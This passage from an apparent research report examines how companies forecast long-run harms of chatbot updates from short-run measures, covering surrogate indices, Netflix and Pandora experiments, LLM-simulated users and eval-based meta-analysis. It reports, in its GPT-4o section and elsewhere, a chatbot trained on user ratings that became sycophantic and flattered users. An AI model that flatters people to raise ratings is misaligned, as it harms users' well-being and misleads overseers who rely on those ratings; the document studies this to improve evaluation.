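Forecasts for simple programmes, such as a cash grant, had an average absolute error of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for programmes that had several components or took a different form for each person. With only 16 treatments to compare, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, forecasts about chatbots may be less accurate, since a new model usually changes many things at once. The evidence on whether longer gaps between the surrogates and the outcome affect the error was also inconclusive.

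Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is cautious when judging a programme meant to help people, because the benefit is probably larger than the forecast. But a harm is probably larger than the forecast too, so a company would be wrong to take a low number as reassurance. The bound is also not dependable, since some forecasts were too high. The nine trials may even overstate the method's accuracy, because researchers tend to pay for long follow-ups when early effects are strong and look likely to last.

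### Agreement about decisions

Online companies often judge a forecast by whether it leads to the right decision, which is separate from whether it gives the right number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, reanalysed 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. They used a metric's daily values over the first 14 days to forecast its average over 63 days. A forecast that predicts a metric from its own earlier values is called an autosurrogate.

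The forecast and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95 percent of the time. The forecast's average error was close to zero. No change that looked good enough to launch based on the forecast was significantly worse after 63 days.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because Netflix would have been right about 90 percent of the time if it had launched nothing. Of the changes it would have launched based on the two-week forecast, 79 percent were significant improvements at 63 days. But it would have launched only 65 percent of all the changes that were significant improvements at 63 days. In a set of 1,000 changes with 95 improvements, for example, Netflix would launch 62 of the 95, miss 33 and launch 16 others by mistake. It would make 49 wrong decisions and so be right about 95 percent of the time. If it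 launched nothing, it would make 95 wrong decisions.

Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable if tests are faster. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up the loss by running about 53 percent more two-week experiments, and shorter tests leave room for many more than that. This reasoning does not apply to harm, because if a company misses a third of its harmful updates, running more experiments does not protect the people who use those updates.

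A forecast can also lead to the same decision as the long-run result but get the size of the effect wrong. Suppose an update raises dependence by 4 points and the forecast is 2. If both numbers are significantly above zero, the forecast counts as a success, even though a company that would tolerate a rise of 2 points might not tolerate 4.

In 2026, Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts, who mostly thought about performance in terms of decisions. The experts broadly agreed that it is hard to improve on a univariate autosurrogate, meaning the short-run effect on the one measure the company cares about. Sigerson and colleagues note that agreement on sign or statistical significance may be easier to achieve than accuracy. Two organisations with indices built from observational data reported that effects on the index were highly correlated with long-run effects. However, companies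 have so few long experiments that their checks often lack the power to detect a failed assumption.

The experts also preferred simple measures because managers want to know why a forecast changed. They said an autosurrogate does badly in several situations, including when the outcome has no obvious short-run version and when a product changes radically. Dependence on a chatbot has no short-run version in the logs, but the company could create one by asking its ten questions after two weeks as well as after six months. Judging by the experts' experience, the two-week answers might be more useful than a long list of usage statistics.

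### Effects that grow or reverse

Netflix's long run was only nine weeks, and some effects take much longer to develop. Pandora, an internet radio service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many adverts as the lowest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a one-month experiment would have got the direction of the effect right but shown only a third of listeners' long-run sensitivity to advertising.

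*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions stabilised in less than six months. An evaluation window that is long enough for one outcome may therefore be too short for another, even for the same product change.

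Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects of advertising without using the random assignment. Several standard methods gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. The observational data suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed that more adverts led more people to pay for the version without them. The surrogate index's mapping from short-run to long-run outcomes usually comes from observational data too, so it may also be biased, although this study did not test the index.

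Sometimes the effect changes direction. In Facebook's experiment without quality controls, users viewed about 0.4 percent more items after one month, before the effect reversed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case at YouTube, which began to show "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less prominently. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases an autosurrogate would have favoured the worse product. The evidence comes from an internal document and from books, and Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error.

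Sigerson and colleagues add an example in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for some users. In the first few days, these users put more effort into refining their searches, and the extra searches could have been mistaken for enthusiasm. They then gradually lost confidence in Bing and returned less often.

Most of the experts nevertheless regarded reversals as rare. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. The experts said reversals are more likely when a company changes the quality or relevance of content, when a game charges its players aggressively, and in some tests of prices. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering is arguably a change in the quality of content, so reversals may not be rare for such updates.

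The experts also agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. An index learned from notification tests, for example, could be very misleading for ranking tests. They preferred indices learned from past experiments to those learned from observational data, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to build one this way.

### Language models in place of users

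Some companies hope to shorten experiments further by asking a language model how people would react. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats the model's answer as a surrogate for the human response. This method again depends on surrogacy and comparability.

They tested the idea on old experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. In 417 of these experiments, one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini ten times to predict each headline's click rate and averaged the answers. They then calibrated the averages by using human click rates for other headlines to learn how to convert the model's predictions into estimates of human responses.

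| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Language model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The uncalibrated model correctly predicted that question headlines would get fewer clicks, but it greatly understated the difference. With the two flexible methods in the last rows, the best estimate was still only about two-thirds of the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods eliminated the error, because the remaining shortfall was within sampling error. That reading is generous, since the data are too noisy to show whether the shortfall was chance.

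Averaging several answers helped, since random variation in a single answer pulls the estimated effect towards zero. But averaging cannot correct the error that arises when surrogacy fails. In a simulation, the researchers calibrated the method on two past treatments, then applied it to a new one that also worked through a route the model's answers did not capture. The true effect was 0.72, and the estimate was 0.14 too low.

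Headlines are about as favourable a test as one could choose. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that the treatments were short texts of a similar kind, and that language models have read a great deal about what makes a headline engaging. It also warns that a calibration may stop working when the provider updates the language model.

To forecast a long-run harm, the company would need two surrogates in a row. It would use the language model's answers to predict users' behaviour in the first two weeks, and that behaviour to predict dependence at six months. The errors multiply, so if the first step recovered 39 percent of an effect and the second recovered half, the final forecast would recover about a fifth of it.

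### From earnings and engagement to harm

None of these tests forecast a harm that a product did to its users, so their relevance depends on how similar the forecasting problems are. The most encouraging results, from GAIN and Netflix, were for outcomes that included the early measurements. The chatbot company's outcome comes entirely after the early measurements, as it did in the nine development trials, the Job Corps test and the HIV trial, where the forecast effects were only about half the size of the true ones. Three results are too few to establish a rule, but a company would be unwise to expect its forecast to be as accurate as GAIN's.

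Job training also ends, whereas a chatbot update keeps affecting people for as long as they use the chatbot. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change violates the classical surrogacy assumption because it continues to influence outcomes after the early measurements. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* deals with this by assuming that earlier treatment affects each period's outcome only through the previous period's surrogates. In its simulations, forecasts were more accurate with a fuller set of surrogates, and the error from missing surrogates varied with the length of the experiment.

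Forecasts of harm are also harder to check than forecasts of employment. In Riverside the true effect was more than five standard errors from zero, so a bad forecast would have been obvious. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to content ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. If the chatbot company had 1,000 users in each group and waited six months, any observed effect between about 0.3 and 3.1 points would be statistically consistent with its forecast of 1.7. The company could therefore find no conflict with its forecast even if the update did nearly twice as much harm as predicted.

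Finally, companies have the least long-run evidence about their worst changes. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams end obviously bad experiments early, which leaves more data for checking forecasts of benefit than of harm. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, which protected users but also meant the company could not observe the effects of six months of use.

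## Model updates that change how early measures relate to later harm

When Athey and colleagues forecast employment in Riverside, their historical sample included people who had gone through versions of the same programme elsewhere in California, although the data did not show which people these were. A company about to release a new chatbot model has nobody in its historical sample who has used the new model. Its short-to-long mapping therefore describes how early measures related to later harm under an older model, and the update may change that relation.

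### The gap between two mappings

As in the bias formulas, *m* is the mapping that the company learns from past users, while *m*₀ and *m*₁ give the average harm at each value of the surrogates for current users of the old model (*W* = 0) and the new one (*W* = 1). We leave out prior characteristics to keep the notation short. Because the company assigned the models at random,

true effect = E[*m*₁(*S*) | *W* = 1] − E[*m*₀(*S*) | *W* = 0],

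forecast = E[*m*(*S*) | *W* = 1] − E[*m*(*S*) | *W* = 0].

Suppose that users of the old model fare today just as they did last year, so that *m* = *m*₀. The forecast is then right about the control group, and the last terms cancel when we subtract the second line from the first:

true effect − forecast = E[*m*₁(*S*) − *m*₀(*S*) | *W* = 1].

The error is the average gap between the new and old mappings from early measures to later harm, across the people who have the new model. When all the historical data come from the old model, the surrogacy bias and the comparability bias add up to this error.

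Wherever the gap is not zero, two users in the experiment with the same surrogate values face different risks if they use different models, so surrogacy fails. Researchers cannot detect this failure from either sample, because the historical sample includes no users of the new model and the experiment has no long-run outcomes yet.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots raised separation distress by about 6 points but barely changed helpfulness ratings. Suppose a company had learned the mapping from helpfulness to distress from users of the cold versions, and used only that to forecast the effect of friendliness. Its forecast would have been close to zero, and the difference between the cold and friendly versions' mappings would have accounted for almost all of the 6 points.

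The assumption that *m* = *m*₀ can fail too. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A session in last year's logs may therefore reflect a different kind of use from a session today, even with the same model. This adds further error if, for example, the change mostly affects heavy users and the update changes their number.

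### Where the lines cross

To keep the numbers small, suppose that the company scores both satisfaction after two weeks and harm at six months from 0 to 10. Under the old model,

harm = 6 − 0.5 × satisfaction.

Average satisfaction is 6 with the old model and 7 with the new one. The old mapping gives an average harm of 3 for the control group and 2.5 for the treatment group, so the company forecasts that the update will reduce harm by half a point.

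Now suppose the new model's line has the same intercept but a flatter slope, so that harm = 6 − 0.2 × satisfaction. At the new model's average satisfaction of 7, average harm is then 4.6, compared with 2.5 on the old line. The true effect is an increase of 1.6 points, but the forecast was a decrease of 0.5. The forecast is therefore too low by 2.1 points, which is the gap between the two lines at a satisfaction of 7.

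A much smaller change in slope would cancel the forecast benefit. With the same intercept, a slope of −3/7, or about −0.43, leaves average harm at 3, the same as with the old model. The company would need to know the new slope to within about 0.07 to be sure that the update does not increase harm.

The result also depends on where the two lines cross. If they cross at a satisfaction of 6, the new line is 4.2 − 0.2 × satisfaction, and the update reduces harm by 0.2 points. The table keeps the new slope at −0.2 and changes only the crossing point.

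| Satisfaction at which the lines cross | Average harm with the new model | True effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| 5.33 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

If the lines are straight, the gap equals the change in slope multiplied by the distance between the new users' average satisfaction and the crossing point. In the first row, this is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The forecast is correct if the lines cross at the new average, no matter how much the slope has changed, and too pessimistic if they cross above it.

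The crossing point is the level of satisfaction at which users of the two models fare equally well. If the lines cross at 0, people who strongly dislike the models do equally badly with either one, and as satisfaction rises, users of the new model do increasingly worse than equally satisfied users of the old one. A company might expect this pattern from a model that pleases people without helping them. A crossing near the old model's average satisfaction is more plausible if the update changes little for the typical user and mainly affects what happens at the extremes.

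In every row, satisfied users of the new model suffer less harm than dissatisfied ones. If the company released the update to everyone and surveyed them six months later, it would find the same reassuring correlation as before, even if the update had raised average harm by 1.6 points. To detect the increase, it would have to compare these users with people who had kept the old model.

### A rating that changes its meaning

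The mapping from an early measure to later harm can also change while its slope stays the same. Suppose that people used to give the chatbot high ratings only when it helped them, and that this help reduces long-run harm by half a point for each point of satisfaction. The new model is exactly as helpful as the old one, but it also flatters people, which raises everyone's rating by one point. Satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, so the company forecasts that harm will fall by half a point. Harm actually stays the same if the flattery is harmless, or rises by 0.4 points if the flattery causes that much harm. In both cases, the lines relating satisfaction to harm for the old and new models are parallel, so comparing their slopes would not detect the change.

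This resembles the clickbait advertisement that Athey and colleagues describe. The remedy is again to add a second measure that flattery does not affect, such as whether users finished the task they came with.

Automated measures can also change in meaning, including those that use a language model to judge a chatbot's replies. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that if the judge is equally accurate for the old and new models, its errors only rescale the measured effect, but if its accuracy differs between them, the measured effect can have the wrong sign. For example, suppose flattery rises from 10 to 15 percent of replies, and the judge never flags a reply that doesn't flatter. If it detects 80 percent of the flattery from both models, the measured rate rises from 8 to 12 percent. If the new model's flattery is subtler and the judge detects only 40 percent of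 it, the measured rate falls from 8 to 6 percent.

### Training on the surrogate

A surrogate's relationship to long-run harm is much more likely to change if the company trains the model on that surrogate. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If users' ratings are among those signals, training favours anything that raises ratings. In the historical sample, ratings may have varied mostly because some people got better answers than others. Training can raise ratings in other ways that were rare before, and the old mapping from ratings to long-run outcomes would predict the same benefit from those increases.

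Teachers judged by test scores face the same temptation. Athey and colleagues mention "teaching to the test" as a case where scores fail to capture an intervention's long-run effect, and suggest that using several tests reduces the problem. For a chatbot, using several measures would help only if the company kept some of them out of training, because a model trained on all of them could learn to improve them all.

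A company can make a surrogate unreliable without training a model on it. One expert consulted by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. If the platform starts notifying everyone every seven days, more people will open the app on day 7 in response. The earlier measure had predicted engagement on day 60 because users were in the habit of coming back on their own.

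Denton and colleagues argue that training chatbots on immediate ratings and comparisons between answers assumes that what people like in the moment is good for them over time. They review evidence that this assumption can be false, but do not measure how much a given amount of training on ratings contributes to harm. They also warn against following some social media platforms in replacing clicks with long-term retention as the target, because people may keep returning to a product they are addicted to. A chatbot company that trained its model to maximise use at six months might therefore get a worse outcome despite the longer horizon.

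### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company training a model on a measure that it also used to judge the result. OpenAI had several candidate improvements, including changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

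The company's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Its account does not include an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's tests before release. But the measures in its A/B tests included thumbs-up ratings, so good results in those tests were weak evidence that the model was good for people. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the release process.

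The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their tests did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model because users in the trial had liked it. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

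OpenAI's account documents a change in model behaviour that the company's early measures missed. It includes no measurements of users' dependence or well-being months later, so nobody can calculate a mapping gap from this case. The case does show how a company can create the conditions for such a gap, and that several changes that look safe separately may not be safe together. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

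### New features and changed habits

A new feature can cause harm in a way that earlier versions of a model couldn't. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Suppose last year's chatbot had no memory and this year's version remembers what users tell it about their families. The company can count the personal facts stored about each user, but the count is zero for everyone in the historical sample, so a regression can't estimate its coefficient. If the company leaves the count out, the mapping predicts the same harm whether or not the chatbot remembers a user's family, if the other measures are equal.

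People also change their habits in response to a new product. Robert Lucas described this problem for economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to compare untried policies. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes those expectations. He distinguished this from estimation error, since even a perfect estimate of how the economy worked before the policy would give the wrong answer if the economy worked differently afterwards.

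His first detailed example, consumer spending, shows how this happens. In the theory he used, people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Suppose they spend 90 percent of any lasting rise in income and none of a one-off bonus. If half of the variation in past incomes was lasting, a regression will show people spending 45 cents of each extra dollar. A government that used this figure to forecast the effect of a permanent tax cut would predict only half of the actual increase in spending, because people who knew the cut was permanent would spend 90 cents of each dollar.

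Users of a chatbot may adapt in a similar way. If the old model often made mistakes, people learned to check its answers, which maintained their own skills. Once they notice that the new model is usually right, they may stop checking. Three sessions a day would then be associated with a greater loss of skill than before. This change might take months, so the two-week evaluation would mostly measure habits formed with the old model.

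Lucas also argued that success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters in the 1970s regularly adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors, which kept their predictions accurate as the economy slowly changed. A chatbot company could do the same by refitting its mapping from early measures to later harm every quarter. Its predictions of dependence might then be very accurate for users of the existing model but badly wrong for users of the next one.

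### Updates that keep acting

Unlike a training course, a model update stays in place after the evaluation window closes. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that when the historical sample contains only the old version of a product, the index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the company measures the surrogates. It therefore misses any later effect of a permanent change on how users develop from one period to the next, or on how much harm goes with a given user state.

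A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the surrogate is the dependence score itself after two weeks. Any difference in dependence shrinks by a tenth every two weeks if nothing renews it, and the new model adds one point every two weeks for as long as people use it. The experiment shows an effect of one point after two weeks. Among past users, a difference of one point at two weeks shrank to 0.9¹² = 0.28 points by week 26, so the company forecasts an effect of 0.28. But people keep using the new model, and by week 26 the true effect is

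1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹² = 7.5 points.

The forecast is too low by a factor of 26, even though the surrogate is the same quantity as the outcome and the questionnaire has not changed.

The new model will probably not stay in use for six months either. If the company replaces it after ten weeks with a version that lacks the fault, the effect builds to 4.1 points and then fades.

| How long people use the new model | Effect on dependence at 26 weeks |
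|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.28 |
| 10 weeks | 1.8 |
| 26 weeks | 7.5 |

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so a company that releases updates every ten weeks has to decide which it wants. The last row is the relevant one if later versions keep the new behaviour, which is likely when each version starts from the previous one.

Sigerson and colleagues list changes made during a long experiment as an open problem. When a company keeps refining one arm, the experiment measures the effect of a sequence of changes, and nobody yet has a good general way to tell how much each one contributed. A system that learns from its users' data will drift even without deliberate changes. For a chatbot, ratings of the new model's replies may become training data for its successor, so a small fault can grow from one version to the next.

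### Methods for lasting and changing treatments

Researchers have developed several alternatives to the standard index for treatments that continue. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes a method that uses data from the experiment itself to fit separate equations for the treatment and control groups, predicting each period's measures from those of the period before. The analyst feeds the predictions back into the same equations until they reach the date of interest. In the dependence example, the analyst would learn that every two weeks users of the new model keep nine-tenths of any existing difference and gain one point, and would correctly project an effect of 7.5 points.

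This works only if the pattern of the first weeks continues. If the new model adds a point in the first two weeks and nothing afterwards, because the early effect came from novelty, the method will project 7.5 points when the true effect is 0.28. If the harm begins only in the third month, the method will project no effect. Small errors also build up over repeated predictions. An analyst who estimated that 85 percent of a difference persists would project 5.9 points, and one who estimated 95 percent would project 9.7.

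The researchers tested the method on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, in an experiment with about 1.3 million users. The treatment put shortcuts to recently used mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat) in people's search history, and the outcome was how many days a week they searched. From the first two weeks of data, the method forecast an effect of 1.347 in week 7, and the actual effect was 1.278. Over all the remaining weeks, its average bias was 0.087, compared with 0.479 for assuming that the early effect would continue. But when the researchers used three or four weeks of data, that assumption had the lower mean squared error because its estimates varied less from sample to sample.

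Tran and colleagues also do not use a historical sample. They borrow from reinforcement learning, where a standard problem is to judge a strategy from data collected under a different one. Their method estimates a value for each state a user can be in, equal to the outcome in the current period plus the discounted expected value of the user's next state. The effect of a permanent update is the average value under the new model minus the average value under the old one. This gives a weighted average of effects over the whole future, with more weight on the near future, so a company that wanted the effect at exactly six months would have to adapt the method.

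The method requires that the recorded state include everything about a user's present and past that affects what happens next, and that the difference between the groups keep developing in the same way after the experiment. In simulations of a streaming service and of patients with sepsis, two periods of data were enough to estimate the effects of treatments of most lengths. The standard index was accurate only for treatments that lasted one period or whose length made no difference. But when the researchers hid a variable that drove the outcome, the method badly underestimated the effect. A chatbot company that had not measured loneliness could underestimate harm in the same way.

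In *Beyond the Experiment Window*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study Airbnb's search-ranking algorithms, using historical data from older algorithms and an experiment on a new one. They assume that an algorithm affects bookings only through the results it displays, since users see nothing else of it. Under this assumption, data on past users who saw similar results can show how people respond to such results, whichever algorithm produced them.

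A chatbot affects its users almost entirely through the replies they read, so if the company treated the replies themselves as the surrogate, surrogacy would be close to true by definition. The difficulty would then be overlap, because a new model may write replies unlike any that past users received. The method also has to estimate how likely each version was to produce a given set of results. In simulations, these estimates became unstable when there were few users, even though a page of search results is far simpler than two weeks of conversation.

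Shi and colleagues also assume that, among past users with the same history, chance decided who had which version, and that people with the same characteristics would respond alike to the same algorithm whichever sample they were in. A company that switches everybody to a new model on the same day doesn't have this random variation in its records. In simulated data, Shi and colleagues' method estimated a twelve-week effect more accurately than the standard index did, but it became biased when they left out users' changing intention to book.

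| Method | Data | What must stay the same | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate index | Past users and a short experiment | The short-to-long mapping, from the old model to the new one | Job programmes, online products and others |
| *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* | An experiment that measures surrogates and outcome repeatedly | How each group's measures develop from one period to the next | Two WeChat experiments and simulations |
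| Tran and colleagues | An experiment that records users' states and outcomes repeatedly | How the difference between the groups develops | Simulations |
| Shi and colleagues | An experiment and past users who got versions at random | How people respond to the same displayed results | Simulations |

The WeChat method and the one by Tran and colleagues can work even if the old model's mapping doesn't hold for the new model, but only if the first few weeks with the new model are a guide to the following months. They also require an outcome that the company can measure during the experiment. Dependence qualifies because people can answer the ten questions every two weeks, but a clinical crisis that typically follows months of use would usually happen too late to be measured.

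### When the old mapping is likely to hold

The old mapping is most reliable when an update, such as faster replies or a higher limit on free messages, changes how much people use the chatbot but not what it tells them. If the update attracts similar people, an extra session with the same model probably has much the same consequences as extra sessions did before. Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing experiments that act through the same mechanisms, so past changes to speed would be a reasonable guide to another change in speed. Chen also requires, among other conditions, that the treatments be similar before applying a model learned from an earlier cohort.

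Updates that change users' experience of the replies only slightly should also produce small gaps. A company can easily misjudge the size of this change. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The amount of retraining is therefore a poor guide to how much users' experience will change. A company can judge this better by comparing both models' replies to the same conversations, including long and emotional ones, and looking for kinds of behaviour that have become more common.

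The mapping from surrogate to harm can change less when the surrogate is close to the harm. If people answer the dependence questions after two weeks, their scores already include the effects of flattery, memory and new habits up to that point, however they arose. Satisfaction ratings include these effects only if people notice them and hold them against the product. But a close surrogate does not solve the problem of lasting treatments. In the example where the forecast was 0.28 points and the true value was 7.5, the surrogate was the dependence score itself.

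The company should also keep the surrogates out of training. It could reserve a survey for evaluation and withhold the answers from the people and systems that train the model. This protection is incomplete because training on thumbs-up ratings may still affect the survey answers. It also weakens if the company tests many candidate models and releases the one with the best forecast. A candidate can have a good forecast because it reduces harm or because the old mapping makes its forecast too optimistic, and picking the best forecast favours both kinds of candidate. If true effects and mapping gaps average zero, vary equally across candidates and are unrelated, a candidate with a forecast of −2 will on average have a true effect of −1.

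The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought it appropriate to adjust a forecast when decision-makers know how a change differs from earlier ones. In the satisfaction example, a company that had trained on ratings might assume that half of the increase came from flattery and count only the other half, which would reduce the forecast benefit from 0.5 to 0.25 points. This is guesswork, but using the old mapping without adjustment also relies on a guess, namely that none of the increase came from flattery.

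The company can get some evidence about the new mapping before it decides. Athey and colleagues propose checking the assumptions on intermediate outcomes, which arrive earlier than the outcome of interest. The company could take users of the old and new models who had the same satisfaction after one week and compare their dependence scores after two. If users of the new model already score higher, the old mapping will probably understate the harm at six months. If the scores are equal, a difference could still appear after the second week.

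## Learning from past updates whether evaluations predict harm

The surrogate index learns from differences between users, but a company that has tracked several past updates through to their long-run results can learn from differences between updates instead. It plots each update's effect on an early measure against its effect on long-run harm and checks whether the first predicts the second. This partly addresses the problem that a new update can change how the early measure relates to long-run harm, because past updates may have changed that relationship too. The more those changes mattered, the more widely the points scatter around a line.

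### From clinical trials to model updates

The approach comes from medicine, where Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed in 1997 that surrogates be evaluated by meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Marc Buyse and colleagues developed the idea in 2000. Each randomised trial supplies one data point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy is how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. Its usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that a straight line can predict from effects on the surrogate. In the 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation of 0.57 gives an R-squared of 0.32, so effects on tumour response accounted for only about a third of the variation in effects on survival.

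Schultzberg applies the idea to AI products, treating each update as a trial. The early measure is an eval, an automated test in which a model completes a set of tasks and a grader, often another language model, scores the answers. The outcome is the update's effect on users in an A/B test. In Schultzberg's main example, a company keeps changing a customer-support chatbot. The eval measures the share of replies that solve the customer's problem, and the outcome is the share of customers who need no human agent and do not come back within seven days. Nobody appears to have tested whether the method can predict dependence at six months.

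### Why surrogacy among users is not enough

Prentice's condition concerns the people within one experiment. Schultzberg proves that it can hold in every experiment without any trial-level surrogacy, and that the reverse can also happen. To illustrate the first case, suppose a company has tried four updates, each of which affected dependence only by changing how many sessions people open a day.

| Update | Effect on daily sessions | Points of dependence per extra session | Effect on dependence |
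|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Surrogacy holds exactly in all four experiments. Yet an update that adds one or two sessions is as likely to reduce dependence as to increase it. An update's effect on sessions cannot help forecast its effect on dependence, because the consequences of a session differ from one update to the next.

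In the second case, every update changes the dependence score by the same amount at two weeks as at six months, but people answer so erratically that a user's early score doesn't predict their later one. An index fitted to past users would have a slope of zero, so it would forecast no harm from an update that adds 3 points. Surrogacy fails because, among people with the same early score, users of the new model later score 3 points higher than users of the old one. Comparing past updates would still give the right forecast, because the early effect has always equalled the later one.

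Developers usually validate an eval by showing that its grader agrees with human raters on individual replies, or that it ranks different models as people do. Neither result shows whether an update that raises the eval score also improves outcomes for users.

### One population of updates

The comparison assumes that the past updates and the new one are independent draws from a single population of changes. Schultzberg calls this the paper's strongest assumption. It is weaker than comparability in one respect, because it lets the mapping from early measures to harm differ between updates. But the new update must be no more unusual than the old ones. If a company trains on users' ratings for the first time, its earlier updates cannot show how that affects the relation between satisfaction and harm.

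### Correcting for noise

Nobody observes an update's true effects, only estimates from a limited number of tasks and users. The errors blur the relation between the two effects. Schultzberg's example has these variances, in squared percentage points:

| | Effect on the eval | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true effects across updates | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of measurement error | 1 | 0.09 |
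| True share of the observed variance | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 |

If the errors in the two columns are unrelated, the observed R-squared is the true R-squared multiplied by both shares. With shares of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The company might then discard an eval that predicts most of the variation in outcomes.

The company can correct for these errors by subtracting their variance, which it knows from its standard errors, before calculating R-squared. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past updates in which the errors varied as much as the true effects. When the true R-squared was 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

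Estimates of an update's effect on dependence would be noisy. With 1,000 users in each group and dependence scores that have a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in each estimate has a variance of 0.45. If the true effects have a standard deviation of half a point across updates, their variance is 0.25, so only 36 percent of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between updates.

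### Release, reject or test

Once the company has corrected the variances, it can decide what to do with a new update whose eval effect it has measured. Schultzberg's rule assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. In the example, the average past update improved the eval by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points, so for a new update

expected effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (eval effect − 0.5).

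The slope of 0.093 accounts for the noise in the new eval result. The true effect varies around the expected effect with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. At an eval improvement of 2.94 points, the expected effect is 0.277 points, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10 percent chance that the update does not help. If the company accepts that risk, it ships any update at or above 2.94 points without an A/B test. By the same reasoning, it rejects any update at or below −3.02 points without a test, and it tests everything in between. It would ship 14 percent of updates, reject 6 percent and test the other 80 percent.

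For a harm, the signs reverse. Let the early measure be the share of replies that encourage dependence, and let the outcome be the share of users above a clinical cut-off for compulsive use after six months. Higher is worse for both. With the same numbers, the company would

- release the update without a long experiment if the share of such replies falls by at least 3.02 points;
- reject it if the share rises by at least 2.94 points;
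- otherwise run the six-month experiment.

The company can now release only 6 percent of updates untested, because the average update in this example slightly increases harm. The next table restates Schultzberg's figures for other strengths of the relation in terms of harm.

| R-squared | Fall needed for release (points) | Released untested | Rejected | Six-month experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
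| 0.3 | 5.36 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 3.02 | 6% | 14% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.73 | 16% | 27% | 57% |

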